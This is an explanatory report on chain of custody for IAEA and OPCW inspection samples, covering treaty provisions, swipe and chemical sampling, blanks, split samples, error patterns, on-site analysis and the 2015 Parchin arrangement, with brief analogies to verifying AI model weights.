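# Chain of custody for samples in IAEA and OPCW inspections, and for AI verification data

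## What chain of custody means in an inspection

Chain of custody is the documented, unbroken record of who held a sample, where, when and in what condition, from collection to the final result. Criminal courts expect such a record for blood and drug samples. International inspectors need one too, but their task is harder because the accused party is a government that controls the site, sends its own people along with the inspectors and can contest the result in front of other governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) do most of this work. Both collect physical traces that may later support a charge of breaking a treaty, and the accused state can ask how the inspectors know that the substance came from its site. An agreement limiting AI development would raise the same question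 about model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and the developer's training logs.

### The two organisations and their treaties

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an autonomous organisation under the United Nations. Its inspectors check compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards (accounting and inspection measures) on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". In practice this means uranium, plutonium and thorium. Each state negotiates its own comprehensive safeguards agreement, starting from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which repeats that phrase and which specialists cite by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

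The word "all" extends a comprehensive agreement to nuclear material that the state has not declared, whereas the older type of agreement depended on verifying declared material at particular facilities (US Congressional Research Service, 2017). An inspector who finds traces of undeclared material has therefore found something the state should have reported to the IAEA.

The OPCW, based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 member states. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, inspects chemical plants, monitors the destruction of stockpiles and investigates alleged attacks. Its Director-General reports to an Executive Council of member states.

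### From a laboratory result to a finding

Governments decide whether a state has broken its obligations, and a laboratory result reaches them in stages. The IAEA first informs the inspected state. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' access, the agency must report results bearing on an open question to the state within thirty days of establishing them. It may not draw a conclusion about that question until the state has had a chance to explain.

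If the explanation fails, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the IAEA. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the Board may act when it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. It does not have to establish that a diversion took place, so unexplained particles could be enough. The Board must first weigh how much assurance the safeguards have given and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. It can then report the case to the UN Security Council, among others.

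Under paragraph 22, most disputes over a safeguards agreement can go to a three-member arbitral tribunal, but disputes over a Board finding under paragraph 19 cannot. A state that rejects such a finding has to challenge the evidence, and the sample is an obvious place to start.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex), the OPCW's Secretariat compiles the laboratory results in the inspection report and describes the equipment and methods used to obtain them. The inspected state receives the report at once and can have its comments annexed. If the report leaves uncertainties, the Director-General asks the state for clarification. If the uncertainties remain, or the facts suggest a breach, he must inform the Executive Council without delay.

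According to IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, the OPCW split the investigative work in Syria between two bodies. A Fact-Finding Mission determined whether someone had used, or had probably used, chemical weapons. An Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019, then investigated some of those incidents to identify the perpetrators. Soil or blood samples can provide strong evidence of whether an attack happened, but identifying the attacker usually requires much more evidence.

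### What the record covers

Custody begins when someone takes the sample. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes guidance for UN investigations of chemical and biological attacks. Under its *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, the team starts documentation and secure storage as it takes each sample and continues both until the sample is destroyed. Custody continues after the first result because a second laboratory would test the remaining material in a dispute.

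Chain of custody is easily confused with continuity of knowledge, a related idea from nuclear safeguards. Continuity of knowledge is the IAEA's ability to account for material or equipment between inspections, which it maintains with seals, cameras and records. If an inspector measures a drum of uranium in March and returns in September, an intact seal and an unbroken camera record let the inspector rely on the March measurement, even though the operator has held the drum for six months. INFCIRC/153 limits the burden on states by requiring that routine inspections at larger facilities be no more intensive than is needed to maintain continuity of knowledge. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper by researchers at Purdue University and two US national laboratories, predicts that the IAEA will depend on it more as nuclear facilities spread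 to new countries.

Continuity of knowledge thus concerns things that stay with the state, while chain of custody concerns things that inspectors take away. The two overlap, since the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists preserving the integrity of samples among the uses of seals and cameras. But a break in chain of custody can be harder to repair. If a seal on a drum breaks, inspectors can measure the drum again, and the glossary treats such re-verification as the final way to resolve the anomaly. If the custody record for a dust swipe has a gap, inspectors may be unable to take an equivalent swipe, because the operator may since have scrubbed the room or torn it out.

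Accuracy is separate from custody. The glossary defines measurement error as the difference between the measured value and the true one. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which the laboratory has to estimate by measuring standards of known composition. The IAEA's error estimates leave out mistakes such as copying a number wrongly. A laboratory that measures the wrong swipe very precisely will therefore report a small uncertainty that doesn't reflect the mix-up.

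Chain of custody also does not establish provenance, or where a substance originally came from. Even a perfect record traces a sample back only to the spot where the inspector collected it. A working group of the OPCW's science advisers listed digital tracking of chain of custody and determination of provenance as separate items in its programme (summarised in OPCW 2019).

### Five ways a true-looking result can mislead

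Even if a competent laboratory reports highly enriched uranium on a cotton swipe or a nerve agent in a jar of soil, the report may point to the wrong conclusion about the inspected state for any of five reasons.

| Explanation | When the problem enters | Can custody exclude it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination by inspectors | During sampling | Yes, with clean kits and blanks |
| Substitution in transit | Between the site and the laboratory | Yes, with seals and a record of every handover |
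| Laboratory error | During storage, preparation or analysis | Yes, if control samples travel with the real ones |
| Innocent contamination already at the site | Before the inspectors arrive | No |
| Planting before collection | Before the inspectors arrive | No |

Contamination by inspectors is a serious worry because the instruments are so sensitive. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, a 2017 account of its clean laboratory in Austria, the instruments can detect uranium and plutonium at weights below one trillionth of a gram, so a speck on an inspector's sleeve could affect a result. The glossary lists the possible sources of cross-contamination as the swipe material, the sampling kit, another sample, the sampling team, and handling after sampling, including the analysis. Custody procedures address each of these. For example, technicians assemble the kits in a clean room, and the team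 can swipe its own hands and clothing before entering the site. If that swipe is clean and the one from the site is not, the inspectors' clothes are an unlikely source of the material.

Substitution in transit means that someone swaps the sample, or adds something to it, on the way to the laboratory. A tamper-indicating seal can show whether anyone has opened the container, and the handover record narrows the suspects to named people who held the sample at known times. IAEA inspectors must examine the container and how the seal is attached, as well as the seal itself, because someone could open a box through a loose back panel without breaking the seal.

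A paper record by itself is least useful against laboratory error. It can expose two swapped vials, but it cannot show that an instrument misidentified a compound. Detecting that requires control samples that travel through the same chain. The IAEA mixes blind controls with the real swipes it sends to outside laboratories, so analysts cannot give the controls special care. The OPCW sends each sample to at least two laboratories, and its *Designated Laboratories* lists chain of custody among the skills on which the OPCW tests them. The "yes" in the table therefore depends on the controls, because with them a state that blames the laboratory has to explain why the same laboratory analyzed the blanks correctly.

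"Exclude" is also a matter of degree for all of these. Fraud or error is still possible with a good record, but the state's explanation then requires that particular people lied or that several independent checks failed together.

Innocent contamination already at the site differs from an error by the laboratory or the inspectors, because the substance really was there but arrived without a breach. For example, a factory might have bought a second-hand machine with the previous owner's dust still on it. Swipe sampling works because such dust is hard to remove. The IAEA began using the method in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors wiped items from a bombed facility with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Dust that survives bombing can also stay on a machine that is sold and shipped overseas. Better custody does not help the state or the inspectors in this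 case, since it only makes it more certain that the particle was on the machine.

A substance planted at a site before inspectors collect samples leaves the same physical evidence as a real violation. The custody record starts at collection, so it cannot show who put the substance there. Both treaty systems let state representatives accompany inspection teams, which makes it harder to allege that an inspector brought the material, but these observers cannot testify about what someone did at the site before the inspection.

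Evidence on these two explanations has to come from outside the chain of custody. Inspectors can swipe many surfaces and check whether the traces match the work the state has declared. Analysis of single particles can reveal several materials or activities at one place. The IAEA also keeps a baseline signature for a location and raises any mismatch with the state. Contaminating one door handle is presumably easy, but creating a consistent pattern across a building's equipment, drains and filters would take much more effort and knowledge. Such reasoning can make planting or an innocent origin implausible, but it depends on judgement about what a site should look like, and a state can contest that judgement long after conceding that the samples are genuine.

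### The legal basis for sampling

Paragraphs 74 and 75 of INFCIRC/153 set out the sampling provisions for comprehensive safeguards agreements. Inspectors may observe the operator taking samples at the points where the facility measures its material, watch their treatment and analysis, and obtain duplicates. They may arrange with the state to have additional samples taken and shipped for the IAEA's own use, and they may apply seals where the detailed arrangements with the state allow it. These provisions were written with bulk nuclear material in mind, the kind that is weighed for accounting. Neither paragraph mentions dust, although paragraph 74 also allows other objective methods of proven technical feasibility.

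The 1997 Model Additional Protocol explicitly provides for environmental sampling. Article 6 allows it during access to declared sites and other listed locations. Article 5.c lets the IAEA choose any location in the country for sampling. If the state cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means. Inspectors must take samples at the chosen location first, and may use visual observation and radiation measurements there only if the results do not resolve the question. The IAEA may not sample over a wide area under Article 9 until the Board approves the method.

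These wider rights apply only where the Protocol does. At the end of 2025 it was in force for 144 states and for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Iran signed it in December 2003 but has not brought it into force. North Korea and Syria are not on the center's list.

The rules for chemical weapons are in Part II of the Verification Annex, paragraphs 52 to 58, and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the annex is as binding on states as the Convention's articles. Under paragraph 52, representatives of the inspected state or facility take the samples at the inspectors' request and in their presence, unless both sides have agreed otherwise in advance. The paragraphs that follow make on-site analysis the preferred option, entitle the state to keep a portion of every sample,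 and call for analysis by at least two laboratories when samples leave the country. Paragraph 56 gives the Director-General primary responsibility for the security, integrity and preservation of samples, and requires him or her to set up a "stringent regime" for handling them.

The rule on who collects samples is different in investigations of alleged use, where Part XI of the annex takes precedence. Paragraph 16 of that part gives inspectors the right to collect samples of whatever types and quantities they consider necessary, and the state must assist if they ask. The state must also cooperate in collecting control samples (Chemical Weapons Convention, Part XI).

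The UN Secretary-General has an investigation mechanism that also covers biological and toxin weapons, for which no standing inspectorate like the OPCW exists. Its sampling appendix, the UNODA text, addresses a problem that the treaty provisions above barely cover. A biological attack may have begun days or weeks before anyone requests an investigation, and local doctors or national authorities may already have collected samples. The UN team has to decide whether to accept the existing analysis, test the same samples again, or take new ones. Accepting the analysis means trusting a record that somebody else kept. Retesting checks the earlier laboratory's work but doesn't show what happened to the samples before the team received them. Fresh samples give the team its own chain of custody from the moment of collection, but the evidence has had longer to degrade and other people have had longer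 to interfere with the site.

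## Collecting, splitting and documenting a sample

A team that takes its own samples can document them from the moment of collection, but their value as evidence also depends on preparation. An inspector who brings too few clean cloths or the wrong bottles may not be able to return before the site has changed.

### Planning what to take

IAEA inspectors follow a separate sampling plan for each facility, according to Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme* (1997). By June 1997, about a year and a half into the programme, inspectors had taken baseline swipes at some 700 points in enrichment plants and hot cells. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In hot cells, operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control.

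Inspectors choose swipe points by studying floor plans and the design information the operator has supplied. According to Susilowati's Indonesian account of the method, *Sampel Usap Lingkungan Sebagai Alat Deteksi Canggih dan Efektif* (2008), inspectors work out how someone might misuse the plant and swipe as close as possible to where material would escape. They also swipe shared spaces, because workers carry dust out of the process area.

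An OPCW team decides in advance how many samples of each kind it needs, and starts the collection forms before it collects anything. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis Relevant to the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an information sheet from about 2014, gives the usual quantities:

| Material | Usual quantity |
| --- | --- |
| Water-based liquid | 250 ml |
| Organic liquid, not a chemical weapon | 5 ml |
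| Organic liquid, chemical weapon or highly toxic | 2.5 ml |
| Soil | 250 g |
| Bulk solid chemical | 10 g |
| Wipe | One for each solvent |
| Paint, rubber or wood | A scraping from the surface |

The lower volume for toxic liquids presumably limits the danger to the people carrying them. For UN investigations of alleged attacks, UNODA advises teams to agree on environmental sample quantities with the laboratories beforehand.

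### Taking a swipe

IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths measuring 10 centimetres by 10 centimetres, each of which picks up millions of dust particles, according to Wagman in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (2022). The clean laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, packed the cloths into about 1,000 kits a year as of 2011, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. Each kit also holds plastic bags, clean-room gloves, labels, a pen, a sample data form and a roll of aluminium foil, which inspectors spread out as a clean working surface. The laboratories certify each batch of cloths by testing randomly chosen cloths for uranium and plutonium, according to Susilowati.

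Inspectors first swipe their own clothing and bag the cloths as a pre-inspection check sample. They then go to the sampling point and open the sealed kit only once they are there. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, a kit holds two pairs of gloves and six to ten cloths, apparently enough for two people at one location.

The two inspectors divide the work so that the one who touches the surface never touches the clean supplies. The "dirty" inspector wipes the surface with a cloth. The "clean" inspector handles the equipment and holds open a small plastic bag for the dirty inspector to drop the cloth into. The small bag then goes into a larger one. Nobody can wipe by hand inside a hot cell, so remote manipulators do it with a different type of kit, and the cloths travel in a shielded container.

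The pre-inspection sample serves as a blank for the inspectors. If it contains the same material as the cloths from the site, the finding is in doubt. Even if it is clean, the inspectors could still have carried material from one room to the next. A field blank checks for this. It is a clean cloth, which can be a spare from the kit, that the team unwraps at the sampling point, handles like the others and bags without touching any surface. Contamination on a field blank points to the air, the gloves, the bags or the handling. Neither the batch test in Austria nor the swipe at the entrance can detect contamination that arises on site. The laboratory stage has its own blind controls.

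Each cloth also needs a label and a form entry linking it to a place, a time and a person. For visits under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA issues a tool kit with a camera, a GPS tool, a laser distance meter and a voice recorder, so the team can record its position without relying on the operator's description of the room. According to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* (2022), inspectors then put the paperwork in the same outer bag as the individually bagged cloths. Keeping a copy of the paperwork elsewhere would preserve the record if the bag were lost.

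### What one particle can do

A short calculation shows why inspectors take such care. Take a sphere of uranium dioxide, a common reactor fuel material, one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Its volume is π/6 cubic micrometres, or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ cubic centimetres. Uranium dioxide has a density of about 10.97 grams per cubic centimetre, so the particle weighs

5.2 × 10⁻¹³ × 10.97 ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹² grams, or 5.7 picograms.

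About 88% of that is uranium, or 5 picograms. The IAEA's instruments can detect less than one picogram, so this invisible speck holds more than five times the amount needed. Mass falls with the cube of the diameter, so a particle about 0.6 micrometres across would still contain a picogram of uranium. A spilled milligram of the powder could in principle yield more than 170 million of the larger particles.

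The laboratory can also measure the particle's enrichment. According to the IAEA's 2011 guide, a one-micrometre particle contains about 10¹⁰ uranium atoms, which agrees with the calculation above, allowing for rounding and assumptions about density. In one common method, an ion beam knocks atoms off the particle and an instrument counts about one in a thousand of them. Under ideal conditions, natural uranium yields about ten million counts of uranium-238 and a hundred thousand of uranium-235. In practice the counts are perhaps a tenth of that. This is enough to measure the ratio of the two isotopes to within 1 to 5%. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235 and weapon-grade material is about 90%, so the laboratory will not confuse them. If a particle of weapon-grade uranium falls from an inspector's sleeve onto a cloth, the laboratory will correctly report weapon-grade uranium on that cloth.

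Simpler checks would miss a uranium particle one micrometre across. The IAEA uses surface monitors to look for radiation on equipment and personal items that come back from nuclear facilities, but in a natural uranium particle of that size only about one atom decays every three or four months. In highly enriched uranium, about one decays each day. In 2011, the X-ray screening of cloths arriving at Seibersdorf could detect no less than about 35 billionths of a gram per square centimetre, equivalent to roughly 7,000 one-micrometre particles. A contaminated cloth can therefore pass screening, and the contamination may show up only weeks later, in the detailed analysis.

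The IAEA does not usually decide a case on one particle. When results do not fit the declared activities, it measures the samples again, takes new ones and asks the operator for more information, as Cooley and colleagues described. If different inspectors then find the same kind of particle on fresh cloths, contamination from the first team's clothing becomes a poor explanation.

Cleanliness on this scale matters far less for the other samples that IAEA inspectors collect, which they use to check a facility's accounts. These samples usually contain grams of uranium, so a stray picogram has no meaningful effect on the result. Inspectors worry more about whether a small bottle represents the whole tank or drum, and they record the item's weight or volume and the operator's own figures for its composition.

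### Taking a chemical sample

In an ordinary OPCW inspection, the state's or the plant's own staff usually fill the sample bottle, because inspectors may not operate any part of a facility and plant staff know which valve is safe to open. This also makes it hard for the state to claim later that an inspector contaminated the sample while collecting it. The inspectors have to make sure that the employee samples the right tank and uses a clean bottle.

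In a paper for its first review conference, the OPCW reported that on some occasions the inspected state had both taken and analysed samples with its own equipment, at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The OPCW attributed this to the aims of initial inspections and to cost. In the United States, *Samples*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another of non-compliance. A facility can comply by handing the sample to the leader of the American host team, who releases it to the inspectors. The record then has to include the handover to this additional custodian.

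The arrangement has also been used in nuclear inspections, as when Iranian staff took samples for the IAEA at the Parchin military site. In Syria, OPCW inspectors also received samples from third parties without having seen them collected.

Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, representatives of the state or the facility take photographs at the inspectors' request. The inspectors check that each picture shows what they asked for, and can have it retaken if it doesn't. Each side keeps a copy, so neither can later substitute a different picture of the sampling point without the other noticing.

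If the team suspects it has found neat agent, meaning the undiluted poison, it dilutes the sample on the spot before collecting and storing it. Dilution matters little if the team only needs to identify the agent. The OPCW's main instrument separates the chemicals in a mixture and identifies each by its mass, usually down to about one part per million. A pure agent diluted a thousandfold is still at a thousand parts per million, but an impurity that made up 0.1% of the original would fall to one part per million, about the lowest level the instrument can usually identify. Impurities can help show how someone made the agent, so for forensic work the team has a reason to dilute no more than safety requires.

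The team also divides the sample at the collection point. The OPCW's sheet describes eight portions: one for the inspected state as a reference, two for analysis on site, and five in reserve for laboratories abroad. Each portion of a 250-gram soil sample would weigh about 31 grams.

Within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, the team gives the state a document with its preliminary findings and a list of every sample it will take off site, the head of the team signs it, and the state's representative countersigns. The countersignature shows only that the representative has taken notice of the contents and does not concede the findings. But it makes it much harder for the state to say later that a listed sample never existed.

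### Split and duplicate samples

A split sample is one sample divided into portions, like the eight portions of soil. A duplicate is a second sample taken separately at the same place and time, such as a second cloth wiped over a neighbouring patch of a wall.

Splitting a sample helps reveal errors and tampering that occur after the division. If one laboratory reports a nerve agent and another finds none in its portion, a laboratory may have made an error or someone may have interfered with one of the containers. Splitting does not reveal earlier contamination, because every portion carries whatever was in the original sample. If the scoop was dirty, every laboratory will find the same contaminant, and their agreement will wrongly appear to confirm the result.

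A duplicate can expose a dirty scoop if the team uses a clean one for the second sample. But duplicates can also differ simply because the contamination at the site is uneven. Neither technique helps against a substance planted over the whole area.

Splitting works best on liquids, which mix well. Soil is more difficult because a few contaminated grains may all end up in one jar, so the team should mix it first if that is safe. Cutting a swipe cloth would be a poor way to split it, because a single particle can only be on one half. The IAEA therefore wipes a surface several times and distributes the cloths. It also needs spare cloths because bulk analysis, which measures all the uranium and plutonium on a cloth together, destroys the cloth. Technicians burn it at 600 °C and dissolve the ash in acid. According to Susilowati, at least one cloth from each sample stays unopened in an archive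 in case an anomaly appears later.

A second cloth wiped over the same wall can come back clean by chance, even if the first picked up enriched particles. If the particles are scattered at random and a swipe picks up one on average, the probability that a given swipe picks up none is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so a clean second cloth would not refute the first. If the average were five particles per swipe, fewer than 1% of cloths would come back clean, and a clean duplicate would be a reason to suspect that something had gone wrong with one of the two cloths.

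### What the state's portion can settle

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may keep a portion of each sample or take duplicates instead. In nuclear inspections, an operator already has its own accounting samples, but the IAEA's 2011 guide describes swipes going to the agency's laboratories, outside laboratories and the archive, with no set for the state. A state that disputes a swipe result has to rely on the agency's archive or on new swipes.

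Suppose the OPCW's laboratories find sarin, a nerve agent, in soil, and the state replies that someone added it during shipping. The two sides could open the state's jar of the same soil together and send the contents to another laboratory. If that laboratory also finds sarin, the state's explanation fails, because its jar had stayed in the country until then. The result is especially convincing because the state had the opportunity and the motive to get rid of the evidence.

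A clean result from the state's jar would be much weaker evidence than a positive one, because it has several possible explanations. Someone may have tampered with the inspectors' portion, as the state says, but the sarin may also have been unevenly spread through the soil or broken down in storage, or the state may have replaced the jar's contents. The Convention sets no storage conditions for the state's portion. An inspectors' seal on the jar and a temperature record would make it easier to check for replacement and breakdown, so a state that expects to dispute results has good reason to ask for both.

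Chemical samples degrade over time. Nerve agents, for example, react with water. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) estimated that the intact chemicals in stored samples might last weeks to months at worst, and months to several years at best. It recommended analysing wipes within a month of collection and storing soil at −18 °C, which should keep a sample stable for up to six months. The Board also advised splitting larger samples early, so that laboratories do not repeatedly warm and cool the whole supply.

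An old soil sample can still contain evidence of sarin. Sarin breaks down first into isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (iPMPA) and then, more slowly, into methylphosphonic acid (MPA). The bond between phosphorus and carbon in these molecules survives, so finding both acids indicates that sarin was once there, especially alongside a known impurity from its production. MPA alone is weaker evidence, because other nerve agents also break down into it. If the soil originally contained only a trace, the remaining molecules may stick to the walls of the container, and a second analysis may find nothing.

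The Board was confident that results from the OPCW's designated laboratories would always be credible, because of the checks those laboratories apply. That confidence does not extend to samples that a state keeps in its own refrigerator. Even for the OPCW's own samples, the Board asked for further work on storage just after sampling and on handling during splitting, so the evidence about this early stage was incomplete. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so laboratories can still measure the isotopes on an archived swipe long after a chemical sample of the same age has lost its agent.

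The state's jar also cannot rule out planting, or contamination by an inspector before the split, because it would contain the substance too.

### Errors at collection

Training aims to prevent errors that nobody can see at the time. By June 1997, more than 90 inspectors had learned to take swipes. PNNL's *Training in Tbilisi nuclear facility provides new sampling perspectives for IAEA inspectors* reports that experts from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have also taught a week-long class every year since 2011 in a closed nuclear facility in Georgia. Most errors leave a recognisable pattern, which the team can spot if it has kept the necessary blanks and records.

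| Error | How it shows up later |
| --- | --- |
| An inspector brings in particles from another plant | The pre-inspection sample matches the site samples |
| A glove or tool carries dust between points | The same material appears at successive points, often in falling amounts |
| Someone swaps two labels | Each result fits the other location better, and photographs contradict the form |
| The team divides soil without mixing it | Competent laboratories report different concentrations, or one finds nothing |
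| Nobody records a dilution | The calculated concentration is too low by the dilution factor |
| The diluting solvent is impure | The same extra compound appears in every diluted sample and in a blank of the solvent |
| The sample stays warm for too long | Laboratories find breakdown products without the intact agent |
| The team collects too little | The first analysis uses up the sample, and nobody can repeat it |

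Some documentation errors are easier to repair than others. Swapped labels can be corrected months later using photographs and position data. If nobody recorded the dilution factor, however, the laboratory can identify the agent but cannot calculate the original concentration from that sample.

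## Analysing on site or removing samples from the country

Once a team has divided and recorded its sample, it has to choose where to analyse it. If chemists do the work at the site, the sample changes hands only a few times and the state can watch, so the state has less reason to fear that industrial or military secrets will leave with the inspectors. But the team has only the instruments it can transport, and only one laboratory analyses the sample. Laboratories elsewhere have more sensitive equipment and can check each other's results, but the state gives up control of the material and the custody record has to cover a longer journey. In the 2013 investigation in Syria, the inspectors did no on-site analysis, and ten to fifteen days passed between collection and the first laboratory reports (Forman and Gregg, 2014, *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, OPCW presentation).

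Nuclear inspectors have little choice but to send swipe cloths off site, because finding single particles takes electron microscopes and mass spectrometers in specialised laboratories. A state that wants to limit what swipes reveal will therefore bargain over who takes them and where, as Iran did at the Parchin military complex in 2015. Chemical inspectors can analyse samples on site or send them away, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires on-site analysis "where possible".

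### How the OPCW analyses a sample on site

The team brings its own instruments, which the Technical Secretariat keeps in its custody, calibrates and protects against alteration. The state may check them at the point of entry and exclude any that lack authentication documents or don't match the approved description. After that check, the state would find it hard to object that the team had used the wrong instruments.

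The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American chemical plants, describes two alternatives. The plant can run the sample on its own equipment while inspectors watch, or the US Army can send a mobile laboratory. The bureau also proposes that the plant first test a sample from the same point with only American officials present. This gives the United States its own result for comparison, but also lets it learn of any problem before the inspectors do.

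With the team's own instrument, the work goes as follows:

1. The American host team and the inspectors agree on the method and on which scheduled chemicals (those on the Convention's three control lists) they will look for.
2. The inspectors split the sample into the usual eight portions, but one of the five reserve portions goes into the joint custody of both teams.
3. The chemists draw the chemicals out of the sample with solvents. The plant may supply these, but only in unopened containers, with certified purity and at least six months before they expire.
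4. They calibrate the instrument, inject a test mixture of known compounds and load the OPCW's database.
5. They run blanks of the solvent, followed by the prepared blanks and samples.
6. They run the test mixture again at the end of the day.

The instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. An automatic syringe injects about a millionth of a litre of the extract. The chromatograph separates the vaporised compounds so that they emerge at different times. The spectrometer then breaks up the molecules of each compound and records the masses of the fragments, and the pattern of masses is used to identify the compound.

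The time of emergence is a second clue, but it varies from one machine to another. Chemists therefore convert it into a retention index, which places a compound between hydrocarbons of known length. The OPCW's test mixture contains these hydrocarbons, with even numbers of carbon atoms from 8 to 24. Suppose the one with 10 carbons emerges after 8 minutes, the one with 12 after 10 minutes, and an unknown compound after 9 minutes. Its index is

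100 × [10 + 2 × (9 − 8) / (10 − 8)] = 1,100.

A compound should have nearly the same retention index on any machine with the same kind of column, so the chemists can compare the index with those in the OPCW's database. The blanks show whether a signal comes from the solvent or from an earlier job. If the test mixture ran correctly in the morning but not in the evening, the instrument may have failed during the day, and that day's results are in doubt.

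### What the restricted software leaves out

A full reading would show everything in the sample, including a company's secret ingredients. The team's computer therefore uses AMDIS, a program that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed. It separates overlapping signals into individual compounds and compares each with the database. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the program displays only the compounds the team is looking for and counts a compound as identified if the match exceeds 80%. A plant that uses its own instrument can install the same program.

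The match score alone does not always identify the compound. Forman and Gregg showed the spectra of two V-type nerve agents that differ only in the shape of a four-carbon chain. Their main fragments had identical masses, and each agent matched its own database entry at 97 out of 100. Both are chemical weapons, so confusing them would not change the finding that a chemical weapon was present. But a harmless compound that resembled an agent could also score well, which is one reason to check the retention index.

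In restricted mode, an agent missing from the database will not appear on the screen, even if the instrument has recorded it. The database held data on about 5,000 chemicals in 2014, whereas the control lists cover tens of thousands, most of which nobody has ever made, according to Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory that the OPCW has designated. The OPCW acknowledges in its information sheet that restricted mode can prevent chemists from fully characterising a sample. It can also hide the impurities that matter for forensic work. In investigations of alleged use, the OPCW does not limit its analysis to scheduled chemicals.

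If a facility insists on restricted output, inspectors also cannot use most of their quicker tools. In 2014, the OPCW's hand-held infrared and Raman instruments, which identify chemicals by how they absorb or scatter light, had no restricted mode, and neither did its smaller mobile gas chromatograph. The larger one had a restricted mode but was bulky and slow to set up. It could not identify ricin or saxitoxin, two toxins on the control lists, so inspectors carried separate test kits for them.

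Sensitivity also limits on-site analysis. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the portable instrument's detection limit at 1 to 10 parts per million and noted that it could show only whether a chemical was present, not how much. Chemical traces in a victim's blood or urine are usually below 5 parts per billion, at least 200 times lower than that limit, so a negative on-site result would be almost no evidence that the chemical was absent.

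These limits matter less in a routine inspection, which aims to confirm that a plant has no undeclared scheduled chemicals in its process. In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial of sampling at plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals (the middle list), and by July 2014 it had carried out 68 of these sampling missions.

### Who decides that a sample may leave

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection team transfers samples to designated laboratories if it "deems it necessary". This provision gives the inspected state no veto. In practice, according to the OPCW, the team leader recommends off-site analysis to the Director-General, who selects the laboratories. The team leader usually does so because the on-site result was inconclusive or the team cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity.

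The state keeps some control over a sample that leaves the country. It holds its own portion, and OPCW rules let it send a representative to watch the analysis, according to Lawrence Livermore. The Director-General must protect the confidentiality of the samples, and the laboratories must return any unused material to the Secretariat. A state that still objects to removal therefore has to argue that these protections are inadequate, or forbid removal in its own law.

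### The American ban on exporting samples

United States law forbids anyone to send a sample from an inspection in the country to a laboratory abroad for analysis. The Senate required this ban, in what is known as Condition 18, when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Lawrence Livermore explained that the ban protects chemical manufacturers' proprietary information, and AI developers could make the same argument for keeping model weights inside their own buildings.

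The ban conflicted with the Convention's rule that at least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample sent off site. The Army's laboratory at Edgewood, Maryland, was one. The State Department chose Livermore as the second in 2000, but the OPCW did not certify it until February 2003. For nearly six years, no sample sent off site could have met both requirements. The conflict had no practical effect, because inspectors had not yet officially collected samples anywhere.

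Certifying Livermore resolved the legal problem, but other governments might still distrust a negative result. Forman and Gregg counted 21 designated laboratories in 17 countries in May 2014, from which a Director-General could choose 210 different pairs. For an American sample there was only one pair, and both laboratories worked for the US government. A rival government could suspect them of protecting their employer if they reported nothing, whereas the United States would find it hard to blame a hostile laboratory if they reported a nerve agent.

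The OPCW can reduce the suspicion without moving the sample. In a 2003 exercise, it sent material from a mock inspection in Singapore to Livermore, along with a quality control sample and a blank, and an OPCW inspector from Zimbabwe checked the seals and weights on arrival. It could supervise the analysis of an American sample much the same way, although the statute would presumably require it to bring the controls to the United States. An observer and controls would make it harder for the laboratories to hide a result, but nobody outside the accused government would analyse the sample.

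### Parchin, 2015

The dispute at Parchin concerned an earlier step, taking the sample. Parchin is a large military-industrial complex in Iran where the IAEA suspected past tests of explosive triggers for nuclear weapons. Regular inspections did not cover it because it was not a declared nuclear facility. In July 2015, as Iran and six world powers concluded a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a road-map for settling older questions. The road-map included a separate, confidential arrangement for Parchin.

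The Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* is a transcript of a draft, which two officials told the AP was no different from the final version. Iran would provide photographs and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns", as well as seven environmental samples from points inside one building and samples from two points outside the complex. The IAEA would ensure the "technical authenticity" of this work. Iran would use its own authenticated equipment, built to IAEA specifications, with the IAEA's containers and seals. The Director General would then make a public visit "as a courtesy by Iran".

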